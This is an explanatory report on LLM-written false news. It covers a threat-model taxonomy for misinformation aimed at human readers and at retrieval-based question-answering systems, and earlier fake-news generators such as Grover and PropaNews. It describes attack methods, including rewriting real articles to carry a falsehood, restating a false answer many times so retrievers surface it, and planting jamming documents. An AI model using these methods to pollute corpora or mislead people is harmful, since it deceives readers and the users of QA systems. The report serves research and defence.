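# False news articles written by large language models: a threat model for human readers and question-answering systems

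## Background: false news, language models and systems that answer questions

A false news article has the form of a news report, but its main claims are untrue. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write one in seconds, in clean prose and on almost any subject. People who come across the article on a website or in a social feed may take it for fact, and so may question-answering (QA) systems, which search the web or a large collection of documents to answer questions in ordinary language. In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Yikang Pan and colleagues (2023) set out a framework for this kind of misuse, generated false articles with an LLM and measured how the articles affected several QA systems.

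### Misinformation, disinformation and hallucination

Suppose a website reports that the council of Port Ellery, an invented town, has voted to close the public library, when the council actually voted to shorten the library's opening hours. The same false sentence could have come from different sources. A resident who left the meeting early may have written it in good faith. A property developer who wants the building may have written it knowing it was false. Or an editor may have asked a chatbot for a short piece on the meeting, and the model, which had no record of the vote, generated a plausible result.

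All three reports are misinformation, which means false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), uses the word in this sense. The developer's report is also disinformation, because the developer wrote it to deceive. The chatbot's report is a hallucination, which is false content that a language model produces without anyone asking for falsehood. A report can be both, because disinformation depends on a person's purpose and hallucination on how the text was produced. For example, the chatbot's report also becomes disinformation if the developer knows it is false and spreads it anyway.

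Usage varies. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* uses "mis-information" only for false information that people share without meaning harm, which would exclude the developer's report. It adds "mal-information" for genuine information shared to cause harm, such as leaked private letters, and avoids "fake news" as too crude and politicised. The broad sense of misinformation is more useful for machine-written news, since neither a reader nor a program can usually tell from an article what its author intended.

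### How a language model writes

A language model takes some text and estimates what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely that token is as the continuation; *Language Models* (2023), a guide for newcomers, stresses that this list of probabilities is the model's real output. The software then picks one token, usually a probable one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "The council voted on Tuesday to close the", a model might give "library" a probability of 0.3, "school" 0.2 and "banana" almost nothing. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

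p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. No term in the product represents whether the text is true. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, doesn't directly teach the model which statements are true either. The model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that the statements in that text aren't labelled "true" or "false".

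Models nonetheless get a great deal right. Thousands of documents place the Louvre in Paris, so the true continuation is also the likely one. Models tend to go wrong on facts that follow no pattern and seldom appear in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

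Kalai and colleagues base their explanation on a comparison of two tasks, writing valid statements and sorting given statements into valid ones and errors. Anyone who has a language model can use it to sort, by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that the model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting, apart from some correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, this gives a minimum error rate. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

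A model can get below the minimum hallucination rate by always answering "I don't know", and developers often train their models further to reduce hallucination. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this by rewarding guesses. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. The journal version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), still describes hallucination as a problem in state-of-the-art models.

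Language models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes, because spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in nearly every document. Fluency is therefore poor evidence that machine-written text is true. A model with no information about the vote in Port Ellery can still write a fluent report of it, including a date and a count of hands. Recent events are especially vulnerable to false reports, because the facts a model learns in training stop when the training ends.

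### What a threat model is

The standard way to think about misuse before it happens in computer security is a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, what they have and know, and what they attack. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen specialists, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do that well enough? For AI, the US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

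The developer in Port Ellery shows why such a statement is useful. He wants residents to believe that the library is already lost. He has a website and access to an LLM. He knows that many residents put their questions to a chatbot, and he attacks the pages that the chatbot searches, not the chatbot itself. Writing this down makes it clear that securing the chatbot's software would do nothing to stop him.

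Pan and colleagues consider an attacker of this sort, who picks a question, chooses a false answer and has an LLM write an article to support it. They assume that the article then reaches the documents a QA system searches. Their threat model also covers a producer with no bad intent whose LLM hallucinates. This departs from normal practice, as NIST excludes inaccuracy that arises without an adversary from its scope. The departure makes sense here because a QA system that retrieves a false page is in the same position whether or not anyone meant to deceive it. Pan and colleagues' cases differ in whether the falsehood is intended, what resources the producer has, and whether the text is for people or machines.

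### How a question-answering system works

A QA system searches a collection of documents called its corpus. The corpus may hold millions of documents, as Wikipedia does, or billions, as the web does, which is too many for any program to read for every question. Most systems therefore use a retriever to select a small number of passages that seem relevant to the question, and a reader to derive an answer from them. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into about 21 million passages of 100 words and passed at most 100 of these to the reader for each question.

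Retrievers come in two main kinds. The older kind matches words, and its standard method is BM25. It scores a passage by adding up a contribution from each word of the question that the passage contains. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give the contribution of one word as

log(N / df) × tf / (k × (1 − b + b × L) + tf)

N is the number of passages in the corpus, and df is the number that contain the word. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. Only one of Shakespeare's 37 plays contains "Romeo", so that word gets a high weight, while "good" appears in all 37 and gets a weight of zero. The count of the word in the passage is tf, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. The settings k and b control how much repetition and length matter; usual values are 1.2 to 2 for k and 0.75 for b. Repeating a word raises the score,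 but by less each time. In a passage of average length, with k at 1.2, the second factor is 0.45 for a word that occurs once and 0.89 for a word that occurs ten times.

Word matching fails when the question and the passage use different words for the same thing. The second kind of retriever, the dense retriever, addresses this by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Karpukhin and colleagues' Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) uses one network for questions and another for passages, each of which turns a text into 768 numbers. DPR scores a passage against a question by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Training on questions paired with passages that answer them raises the scores of those pairs above the scores of mismatched ones. Since a passage's embedding does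 not depend on the question, DPR can compute all 21 million passage embeddings in advance.

Karpukhin and colleagues give the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The answer is in a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron". BM25 cannot match "bad guy" to "villain", whereas DPR can place the two close together. On questions that people had typed into Google, the 20 best passages from DPR included the answer 78.4 percent of the time, against 59.1 percent for BM25. On another set of questions, SQuAD, BM25 did better, by 68.8 percent to 63.2. They attribute this partly to SQuAD's question writers, who had the passage in front of them and tended to reuse its words. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports a replication in which a mixture of the two methods did best in most cases.

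The same survey notes that a reader cannot recover if the retriever fails to return a passage containing the answer. The reader also receives any false passage that the retriever ranks near the top. This can happen because both kinds of retriever measure how well a passage fits a question, and a false passage can fit perfectly.

Early readers copied their answers from the retrieved passages. DPR's reader, for example, scored every passage and every stretch of words within it, and returned the best stretch from the best passage. In newer systems the reader is usually an LLM. The program puts the retrieved passages and the question into one prompt, and the model writes an answer token by token, as it would continue any other text. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If a user asks what year *The Magic Flute* premiered, the system retrieves passages about the opera and writes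 "1791", perhaps with a link to the page it used.

RAG is among the main remedies for hallucination, because the model no longer has to rely on what it learned in training. Jurafsky and Martin describe the benefit in terms of "trusted documents", and it depends on the documents being reliable. Researchers had mostly built and tested QA systems on Wikipedia, which is fairly reliable, but Pan and colleagues tested them on corpora that contained false generated documents. This problem, which they call misinformation pollution, cut the systems' accuracy by as much as 87 percent.

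### Chatbots with web search and research agents

A chatbot with web search is a RAG system whose corpus is the web, where anyone can publish. The basic RAG design runs one search for every question, but this kind of chatbot can decide whether to search at all and which collection to use, which Jurafsky and Martin call agent-based RAG. It may also have a reranker, which reorders the passages before the LLM sees them.

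Some questions need more than one search. To find out who chaired the meeting at which Port Ellery's council cut the library's hours, a system may first have to find the meeting's date. Multi-hop retrieval adds the documents from a first search to the question and then searches again. A research agent extends this process by searching repeatedly, reading many sources and writing a report. Reading more sources gives it more chances to notice that one of them is wrong, but a false page from the first search can also supply the names and dates used in the second. Wei and colleagues list this spread of errors across steps among the weaknesses of LLM systems that browse the web.

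### Exact match

Researchers usually use exact match (EM) to measure how much false documents harm a QA system. EM is the percentage of questions for which the system's answer is identical to an accepted answer, after the scoring program has removed trivial differences such as capital letters, punctuation and articles. For example, one of Pan and colleagues' questions is what minimum effectiveness Dr Anthony Fauci hoped for, in June 2020, from a COVID-19 vaccine. The accepted answers are "70 percent", "70 to 75" and "70 to 75 percent". The answer "70 percent." is scored as correct, while "50 percent" and "at least 70 percent" are both scored as wrong, even though "at least 70 percent" is correct.

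Exact match's strictness lowers LLMs' scores, because they tend to phrase answers in their own words. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested two recent models on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2 on exact match and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.7. When another LLM checked the failed answers and those that meant the same as an accepted answer were counted as correct, the scores rose to 92.8 and 91.7.

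A low EM score therefore partly reflects how a system words its answers. Comparing one system's scores before and after someone adds false documents is more reliable, provided the system's phrasing stays roughly the same. Even then, a fall in EM shows only that the system lost correct answers. Measuring how often it gave the false answer an attacker wanted requires a separate metric.

### Two paths to harm

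The false report from Port Ellery can mislead a resident in two ways. The first is that she may read it herself. She then sees the whole article, with its headline, its style and the name of the site, and she can weigh these or ignore them. The article does harm this way only if it convinces her.

Or she may ask a chatbot whether the library is closing. The retriever finds the article, the reader uses it to write an answer, and she gets a sentence or two in the chatbot's usual even tone, perhaps with a link that she does not follow. Here the article has to rank high for her question and then shape the answer, and it may do both even if its prose would not have convinced her had she read it herself.

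## The taxonomy: three properties and four cases

The person behind a false article may be mistaken or lying, and may be writing for readers or for the chatbot that readers consult. A table in the first version of *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, from May 2023, sorts generated articles along these lines. Its columns are three yes-or-no properties (malicious, resourceful and customised), and its rows are the four ways of using an LLM that Pan and colleagues tested, which they call GENREAD, CTRLGEN, REVISE and REIT. The main text of the later version, from the 2023 EMNLP conference on language processing, omits the table and presents the four cases as simulations of different groups of misinformation producers.

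### What the properties mean

An article is malicious if its producer intends the falsehood, whatever the motive. A story that a resident invents to save the Port Ellery library is therefore malicious, as is the property developer's. If an ordinary user asks a harmless question and gets a wrong answer, that answer is not malicious.

A producer is resourceful if they have resources that ordinary users lack, whether or not they are ingenious. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the resource is a factual article written by a human, which the model can alter.

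An article is customised if its producer designs it for a machine audience, such as a question-answering system. A customised article doesn't have to look real to people, as long as it changes the system's answer.

Two of these properties describe the producer and one describes the text, but all three affect the model's instructions. Each instruction in the experiments has two parts. The instruction text sets general features of the output, such as length, style and format, and the target text supplies the subject. A malicious producer puts a false answer into the target text, and a resourceful one adds a real article. For customised text, the instruction text asks for something other than an article. Every case uses the same model, text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3.5), without worked examples.

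### The four cases

Pan and colleagues illustrate all four cases with the vaccine question about Dr Anthony Fauci, who headed the US institute for infectious diseases. The correct answer is 70 percent and the false one is 50 percent. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write five short, plausible false answers to each question, then randomly picked one that matched none of the accepted answers.

GENREAD has none of the three properties. Its instruction text is a request for a background document that answers a question, and its target text is the question alone. The name comes from *Generate rather than Retrieve*, a 2022 paper by Wenhao Yu and colleagues, who had a model write its own background documents to answer questions better. GENREAD documents can be entirely correct, and this case covers those that aren't. For the Fauci question, the model wrote that he would be satisfied with 50 percent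 and that 70 to 75 percent would be ideal. The model included the correct figure but attached it to the wrong claim.

CTRLGEN covers only malicious use. The instruction text asks for a background document that supports a given opinion, and the target text contains the question and the false answer. This simulates a propagandist who has already settled on a story, such as that Donald Trump won the 2020 presidential election, and wants an article to support it. The resulting passage about Fauci gives his full job title, reports his hope for a vaccine at least 50 percent effective, and adds that he based this on data from the trials then under way. The model made up that explanation to fit the answer it was given.

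REVISE is malicious and resourceful. The target text now includes a real article as well as the question and the false answer, and in the instruction text the attacker asks the model to make the article support the false answer with as few changes as possible. The example article is about an early trial of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which had produced an immune response in 98 percent of cases. The model wrote that the vaccine had met Fauci's minimum and also changed the 98 percent figure to 50 percent, so the article contains two false numbers, although the attacker wanted only one. The company, the trial and the announcement are still real, and a reader who looked them up would find them.

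REIT is malicious and customised. The attacker uses the same target text as in CTRLGEN but changes the instruction text to have the model restate the false answer in ten different ways. The output is a numbered list of sentences, each giving 50 percent as Fauci's minimum in slightly different words. Few people would take it for a news report, but every sentence closely matches the question a retriever is searching for. REIT did more damage to the tested QA systems than any other case.

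### The eight possible combinations

Three yes-or-no properties give eight possible combinations, and the four cases cover half of them. In the table below, the Port Ellery examples illustrate the combinations that Pan and colleagues do not cover.

| Malicious | Resourceful | Customised | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | GENREAD: an LLM makes a mistake in answering an ordinary question. |
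| Yes | No | No | CTRLGEN: an LLM writes an article around a chosen falsehood. |
| Yes | Yes | No | REVISE: an LLM alters a real article to carry the falsehood. |
| Yes | No | Yes | REIT: an LLM restates the falsehood many times for a machine. |
| No | Yes | No | Illustration: the local newspaper has an LLM summarise its private archive of council minutes, and the model confuses two votes. |
| No | No | Yes | Illustration: a volunteer has an LLM write a page of questions and answers for chatbots to find, and one of the opening times is wrong. |
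| No | Yes | Yes | Illustration: the council has an LLM turn its records into thousands of short pages for chatbots, and one wrong entry spreads to hundreds of them. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Illustration: the developer hires a firm that alters real reports of the vote and words them so that chatbots will retrieve them. |

The additions are all plausible. Website owners have long written pages with search engines in mind, usually without meaning to deceive, and an LLM that helps them can make mistakes. The council's error could also do more harm than a GENREAD error, because a resident's chatbot would find the same wrong entry on many pages and might treat the repetition as agreement among sources.

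The most dangerous attacker in the table has all three properties, and researchers have since built attacks that fit this case. Fact2Fiction, an attack described by Wei and colleagues, targets fact-checking programs that split a claim into smaller claims and look for evidence on each. It fabricates evidence to match the way the program splits the claim, which takes an understanding of the target that most chatbot users don't have.

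The four cases fill only half of the table, but they are a good basis for experiments. CTRLGEN differs from GENREAD only in malice, from REVISE only in resources and from REIT only in customisation, so a researcher can compare it with each of them to estimate what that property contributes. These comparisons don't show how the properties combine, for example whether a text aimed at machines works better when it starts from a real article.

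Document length confounds even the single comparisons, because a longer document gives the retriever more passages to find, whatever its author intended. Pan and colleagues generated one document per question and cut the documents into 100-word passages. For 1,500 general-knowledge questions, this gave about 4,100 GENREAD passages, 3,000 REIT passages and 1,700 CTRLGEN passages.

### Where the properties fall short

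The original table marks REIT as not resourceful, which is its least convincing entry. Pan and colleagues say that REIT takes a modest amount of knowledge about the targeted system. The attacker has to know at least that a machine will pick out passages because they resemble the question. REVISE is marked as resourceful, but it takes only a relevant article, which anyone can copy from a news site. If resources are things that ordinary users lack, the label fits REIT better than REVISE.

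Security researchers usually avoid this problem by treating knowledge as a separate item, as NIST does. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on LLMs, gives it a column in its table of threats. Attacks are white-box if the attacker knows the inner workings of the target, and black-box if the attacker sees it only from outside. Tampering with a model is white-box, and offering users a fake plugin is black-box. REIT would be black-box, since nothing in its instruction depends on how a particular retriever or reader works. Fact2Fiction requires the attacker to know more about the target. A column for knowledge would distinguish these two attacks, and the property "resourceful" could then refer to material things such as archives, staff and money.

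Customisation has a different problem because texts can be tailored to people as well as machines. In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, Macko (2026) had 16 freely downloadable models write 17,280 texts in ten languages about six disinformation narratives on politics and health. The instructions named a platform (Mastodon, Telegram or X) and in most cases also a group of readers, either European conservatives or city dwellers. Three other LLMs then scored how well each text suited its audience, from 0 for no tailoring to 3 for the best. The models adapted to platforms slightly better than to groups, and did both far better in English than in the other languages. The scores measure tailoring as judged by LLMs, not whether the intended readers would find the texts more convincing. They do show that a generic article differs from a Telegram post written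 for conservatives, yet Pan and colleagues' table would class both as CTRLGEN. Naming the audience as readers in general, a particular group or a machine would be more informative.

The properties also don't cover how an article reaches its audience. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) lists four things that a propagandist needs: a model that can write realistic text, reliable access to it, a means of distributing the text, and an audience that the text can influence. Someone can intervene at each of these points. For example, an LLM developer can restrict who uses its models, and a social media platform can require proof that an account belongs to a real person. Pan and colleagues skip distribution by placing the false documents directly in the corpus. Their table therefore puts the Port Ellery developer in the same row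 whether he posts his article on a blog that nobody reads or publishes it in a local newspaper that he owns.

This omission matters a great deal for estimating how likely a system is to retrieve a false page, but less for an experiment on what happens after it does. A CTRLGEN article in a trusted newspaper may well be a greater threat than a REIT list on an obscure site, even though REIT did more damage in the experiments.

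### Intentions and degrees

Malice is the hardest of the three properties to observe. An outsider can recognise the REIT list as odd and can sometimes find the original of a REVISE article, but a GENREAD error and a CTRLGEN lie may look identical.

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this point. It studies how much work generated misinformation makes for fact-checkers, and tests GENREAD, REVISE and other methods on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It counts GENREAD as a method of generating misinformation, although its version of the prompt only asks for an informative article with specific facts. A fact-checking program with web access found support for 53.1 percent of the claims in the GENREAD articles, compared with 39.7 percent when the prompt explicitly asked for misleading articles. This gap is smaller than one might expect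 between a harmless request and a request to mislead.

The comparison is rough. Models often refused the outright request, so the articles it produced come disproportionately from the more compliant models, and a claim without support on the web isn't necessarily false. But Huang and colleagues also had an LLM rate how authoritative the sources in each article seemed, and articles from the harmless request scored 79.2 out of 100, against 51.5 for those from the outright request. A reader who associates deception with poor sourcing would therefore suspect the wrong articles.

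People with good intentions can also generate text that a propagandist would want. Half of Macko's instructions asked for texts against the disinformation narratives, but about as many of the resulting texts agreed with the narrative as disagreed with it. Macko suspects that describing the narrative in the instruction tilted the models towards it. A campaigner who used these models to rebut a rumour and didn't read the results could easily end up spreading it.

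Some people don't care whether what they publish is true, which places them between the liar and the honest user. Suppose someone runs a website of LLM-written local news for the advertising income and never checks the articles. The owner doesn't want the articles to be false, so they aren't malicious in Pan and colleagues' sense. But it seems wrong to put the site in the same row as a student who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot, because the owner could foresee the errors and chose not to look for them.

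The other two properties, resources and customisation, also come in degrees. Resources can range from one copied article to a newsroom. All four cases start from the same question that the researchers later put to the QA system, so a CTRLGEN article is partly shaped for retrieval even though the table lists it as not customised. Yes-or-no values are convenient for an experiment with four conditions, but a scale like Macko's would preserve more detail when assessing a real campaign.

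### Sorting by subject and kind of error

Other researchers have sorted generated misinformation by what is in it. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, use five dimensions.

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Types | Rumours, fake news, clickbait, conspiracy theories, cherry-picking, misleading claims |
| Domains | Politics, law, finance, healthcare, environment, science, education, social media |
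| Sources | Hallucination, arbitrary generation, controllable generation |
| Intents | Intentional, unintentional |
| Errors | Total fabrication, unsubstantiated content, false context, incomplete fact, outdated information, ambiguous description |

"Sources" here means how the model came to produce the falsehood. In arbitrary generation, the user asks for misinformation and lets the model choose the content, and in controllable generation, the user supplies a text or a claim to work from.

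The dimensions overlap in places. A story can be fake news and clickbait at once, and social media is a place of publication, while the other domains are subjects. Intent follows from source, because Chen and Shu class hallucination as unintentional and the other two sources as intentional. But they also point out that a model can hallucinate in any kind of generation, so one article can contain both intentional and unintentional falsehoods. In the CTRLGEN passage about Fauci, for example, the 50 percent was intentional, but the model added the story about the trial data on its own. Pan and colleagues' table has a single value for intent for the whole article.

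The most useful addition is the list of errors. A false report on the Port Ellery library could be a total fabrication. It could also contain outdated information, such as an abandoned plan from five years ago presented as news. Or it could contain an incomplete fact, for example by saying that the council voted for cuts at the library without mentioning that they affected only the opening hours. A fact-checker can refute the fabrication by looking up the vote. The incomplete report is harder to refute because everything in it is true. Pan and colleagues use questions with short answers, so they consider only falsehoods that can be given as a wrong answer.

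However, Chen and Shu have no dimension for the audience or for the producer's resources. The CTRLGEN passage and the REIT list about Fauci would both count as healthcare misinformation that someone generated intentionally from a supplied claim, with the same fabricated figure, and might differ only in type. Yet only the passage could fool a newspaper reader, while the list is the greater danger to a QA system.

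Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, also sort by error, this time with QA systems in mind. Preslav Nakov, one of Pan's co-authors, worked on this paper too. To test a defence for systems that write long answers, they had the model GPT-4o-mini corrupt real passages in four ways:

- Unambiguous: the model changes one checkable fact, such as a year or a name.
- Conflicting: it reverses a claim, so that "was not convicted" becomes "was convicted".
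- Misleading: it keeps to true statements but selects or frames them so that they suggest a wrong conclusion.
- Fabricated: it adds plausible details that don't exist, such as an invented committee.

Each of these is a small alteration to a real text, so all four would fall in the REVISE row of Pan and colleagues' table, which is broader than its single example suggests. A defence that works against one kind of REVISE article may fail against another. A program that looks for contradictions between passages has a fair chance of detecting a reversed verdict, but a misleading passage may not contradict anything.

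### Sorting by the role of the model

In all these schemes, the LLM is the tool that produces the falsehood. Because LLMs now do other jobs as well, Wei and colleagues distinguish three roles. An LLM is an attacker when someone misuses it to produce or spread misinformation, a defender when it helps to detect or correct misinformation, and a victim when misinformation or a hidden instruction misleads it while it is checking something.

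They combine the roles with four layers where an attack, weakness or defence can lie. The content layer is the article itself. The social layer consists of the comments, shares and accounts around it. The evidence layer is the material that a fact-checker consults, such as websites and databases, and the verification workflow is the steps of the checking process. An attacker can work on the first three. For example, the Port Ellery developer could have an LLM write the false report, comments on it from twenty invented residents, and supporting documents for fact-checkers to find.

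The social layer covers much of what Pan and colleagues leave out about distribution. The evidence layer includes the suppression of true information, which doesn't fit in their table. Wei and colleagues cite attacks that plant "jamming" documents in a corpus to make correct evidence harder to retrieve or use. An attacker who does this may not need to write a false article.

The framework also helps to show where defences are missing. Wei and colleagues list known attacks in each layer next to the defences that researchers have proposed. They found no defence aimed directly at misinformation personalised to its readers.

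Some cases fit the framework badly. Its victims are mainly fact-checking systems. The resident who asks a chatbot whether the library is closing isn't using one, although a false page can mislead her chatbot in much the same way. Wei and colleagues discuss such damage to question answering under the attacker's content layer, as an effect of generated text, but put planting documents in a RAG corpus under the evidence layer, even though the two can be the same act.

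The framework has no column for the producer's resources and no obvious place for accidents. Its attacker role covers misuse, but the GENREAD document about Fauci doesn't involve any. Someone asked a reasonable question and the model got the answer wrong. If that person publishes the document, a fact-checking program may later retrieve it as evidence, and it will mislead the program just as a planted document would.

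## Earlier neural fake-news generators and what changed with LLMs

Programs could write false news articles several years before ChatGPT. To explain why they used an LLM, Pan and colleagues cite three older generators: Grover from 2019, InfoSurgeon from 2021, and a 2022 program that inserts propaganda into real articles. They describe all three as sequence-to-sequence (Seq2Seq) models whose articles contained occasional mistakes of grammar and common sense, "making them not deceptive enough to humans". However, Grover was not a Seq2Seq model, and readers' ratings contradict part of this assessment of the articles.

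A Seq2Seq model has an encoder, which reads the whole input, and a decoder, which writes the output token by token using the encoder's output. Engineers usually train such a model for one task, such as translation. Grover is instead an early, specialised relative of today's LLMs. It has no encoder and shares the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, so it writes from left to right and treats its input as the beginning of the text. GPT-3.5, the model in Pan and colleagues' experiments, works the same way. *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection* (Huang and McKeown, 2022), which introduced the propaganda generator, also calls Grover a Seq2Seq model, although it notes elsewhere that Grover shares GPT-2's architecture.

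### Grover: an article from a headline

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover to study an attacker who wants false articles on a chosen subject. GPT-2 could already write realistic text, but the main way to steer it was to write the opening by hand. Grover divides an article into five fields and learns their joint probability:

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

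A user can fill in some of an article's fields and have Grover generate another. Special markers show where each field starts and ends. One field is the domain, the news site's address, which indirectly sets the style. In one example, the researchers supplied a domain, a date and a headline about a link between vaccines and autism. Grover wrote the body, then invented an author, then replaced the headline with a more realistic one.

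Grover takes the false claim from the headline. It cannot keep the rest of the story accurate, so it also makes up names, quotations and figures to go with the claim.

Zellers and colleagues trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 sites, published between December 2016 and March 2019. They split each article's fields at random into two groups and had the model predict one group and then the other, so it learned to work from incomplete information. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and took two weeks to train on 256 cores of Google's specialised AI chips.

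The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge how credible the articles were. The articles came from four groups of 100: real news from outlets such as Reuters and the *Guardian*, propaganda from sites such as Infowars and Natural News, news Grover generated from the metadata of the real news, and propaganda it generated from the metadata of the human-written propaganda. Three workers rated each article from 1 to 3 on whether it seemed to come from a trustworthy source. Grover's news scored lower than real news, but its propaganda scored 2.42, compared with 2.19 for the human-written propaganda.

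In one pair of articles, a Natural News piece against adding fluoride to drinking water scored 1.7 for trustworthiness, while Grover's version, in the style of the *Huffington Post*, scored 2.7. Grover's version calls fluoride the "gold standard" in tooth care, then blames it for a rise in tooth decay, and ends by warning against "over-medicating the fluoride vaccine", which does not exist. The workers seem to have responded more to the sober tone than to the content. The question encouraged this, since Zellers and colleagues intended it to emphasise style.

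### Grover as a detector

Zellers and colleagues also adapted Grover to classify articles as human-written or machine-written. After training on 5,000 articles of each kind, it classified 92 percent correctly when the machine-written articles came from the largest Grover model. The best other detectors reached 73 percent.

They trace Grover's advantage to the way the software picks tokens. If it picks freely from all the probabilities, it occasionally chooses a very unlikely token, and the text then drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. The usual remedy is nucleus sampling, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up a share p of the probability, for example 96 percent. Human writers don't observe this limit. The chance that a human text of n tokens stays within it throughout is

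pⁿ

With p at 0.96, the chance that a human-written text contains no improbable words is under 2 percent at 100 tokens and practically zero for a full article, so an article without any is suspicious. But the cutoff for what counts as improbable depends on the generator's probabilities, so a detector that resembles the generator has the best chance of noticing that these words are missing.

This also makes the detector dependent on having examples from the generator it is meant to catch, or from a similar one. When the researchers had few examples from the largest Grover, accuracy stayed around 50 percent, no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised it to about 78 percent. The detector also recognises machine authorship, not falsehood, so it would flag an accurate report about the Port Ellery library if a program had written it, and pass the developer's lie if he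 had typed it himself.

### InfoSurgeon: an article from edited facts

Grover's user can choose the headline but not which facts in the story to change. InfoSurgeon, by Yi Fung and colleagues, makes it possible to change specific facts. As Huang and McKeown describe it, the program extracts "knowledge elements" from a real article, such as people and organisations, the relations between them, and events, then generates a new article from an altered set. In the Port Ellery example, one element would be the council's vote to shorten the library's hours, which would be changed to a vote to close the library. Because the researchers choose the alteration, they know which part of the new article is false. This helps them train a detector, which was InfoSurgeon's main purpose.

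The prose was a weak point, at least in an outside test. Zhang, Gu and Plummer (2021), in *Show, Write, and Retrieve*, adapted InfoSurgeon's generator to their own task, which was to write an article from details such as the headline, the date and a picture caption. They measured its perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts the text of real articles:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

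On *New York Times* articles, InfoSurgeon's generator had a perplexity of 41.8, meaning that it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 42 equally likely tokens. The smallest GPT-2, with no extra training on news, had a perplexity of 23.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute the generator's higher perplexity to the Seq2Seq design, which they think makes it hard to use the knowledge in a pretrained language model.

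The test was somewhat unfair to InfoSurgeon, whose generator normally works from the facts of a complete article. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts real articles, not how convincing its own articles are. Still, the result suggests why the field moved away from this design. A generator that already encodes broad knowledge of the world can fill in an article from very little input.

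### A false sentence in a real article

Huang, McKeown and their colleagues wanted to train detectors for disinformation that people write. They first read about 40 false articles from untrustworthy websites. More than 55 percent mixed true and false claims, usually with only one or two false ones. About a third used propaganda techniques. Grover's articles were a poor model for this kind of writing because nearly everything in them is invented.

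Huang and McKeown's generator starts from a real article and changes very little of it. A summarisation program first finds the most important sentence, and the generator removes it. BART, a Seq2Seq model, then writes a replacement. Its encoder processes the text on both sides of the gap, so the new sentence can fit both. When Huang and McKeown used Grover to write the replacement sentence instead, its output was less useful for training detectors, probably because a left-to-right model doesn't use the text after the gap.

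A fluent replacement may simply repeat the original in other words. To discourage this, they trained BART with a reward:

r(y′) = −P(y* entails y′)

y* is the original sentence, y′ is the replacement, and P is another model's estimate of the probability that the replacement follows from the original. The reward is highest when the replacement doesn't follow. During training, BART wrote two versions of each replacement, one by picking tokens with some randomness and one by picking the most likely tokens. If the random version earned the higher reward, training made it more likely. This cut the share of replacements that still followed from the original from 7.8 percent to 3.2 percent, and a filter removed most of the rest.

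The generator then adds propaganda to some of the articles. One technique is an appeal to authority, in which BART invents a supporting quotation from an expert or from someone named in the article. The other is loaded language, in which a second version of BART inserts an emotive word, changing "clashes" in Cairo to "deadly clashes". In the paper's main example, a Reuters report from Libya says that rebels blamed NATO for an air strike and that NATO was still investigating. The generator adds a sentence in which United Nations officers conclude that a NATO strike hit several vehicles.

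A sentence that doesn't follow from the original could still be true, so about 400 crowd workers looked for supporting evidence in trustworthy news media and had to mark the sentence as inaccurate if they found none. The finished dataset, PropaNews, has 2,256 articles, half of them real.

Other workers rated the plausibility of 100 of the false articles from 1 (probably contains inaccurate information) to 3 (probably doesn't), with 2 meaning "not sure". The average was 2.25, compared with 2.15 for 100 articles generated by Grover. The best of four detection programs, RoBERTa, classified only 69.8 percent of the PropaNews test articles correctly, and the weakest was close to guessing.

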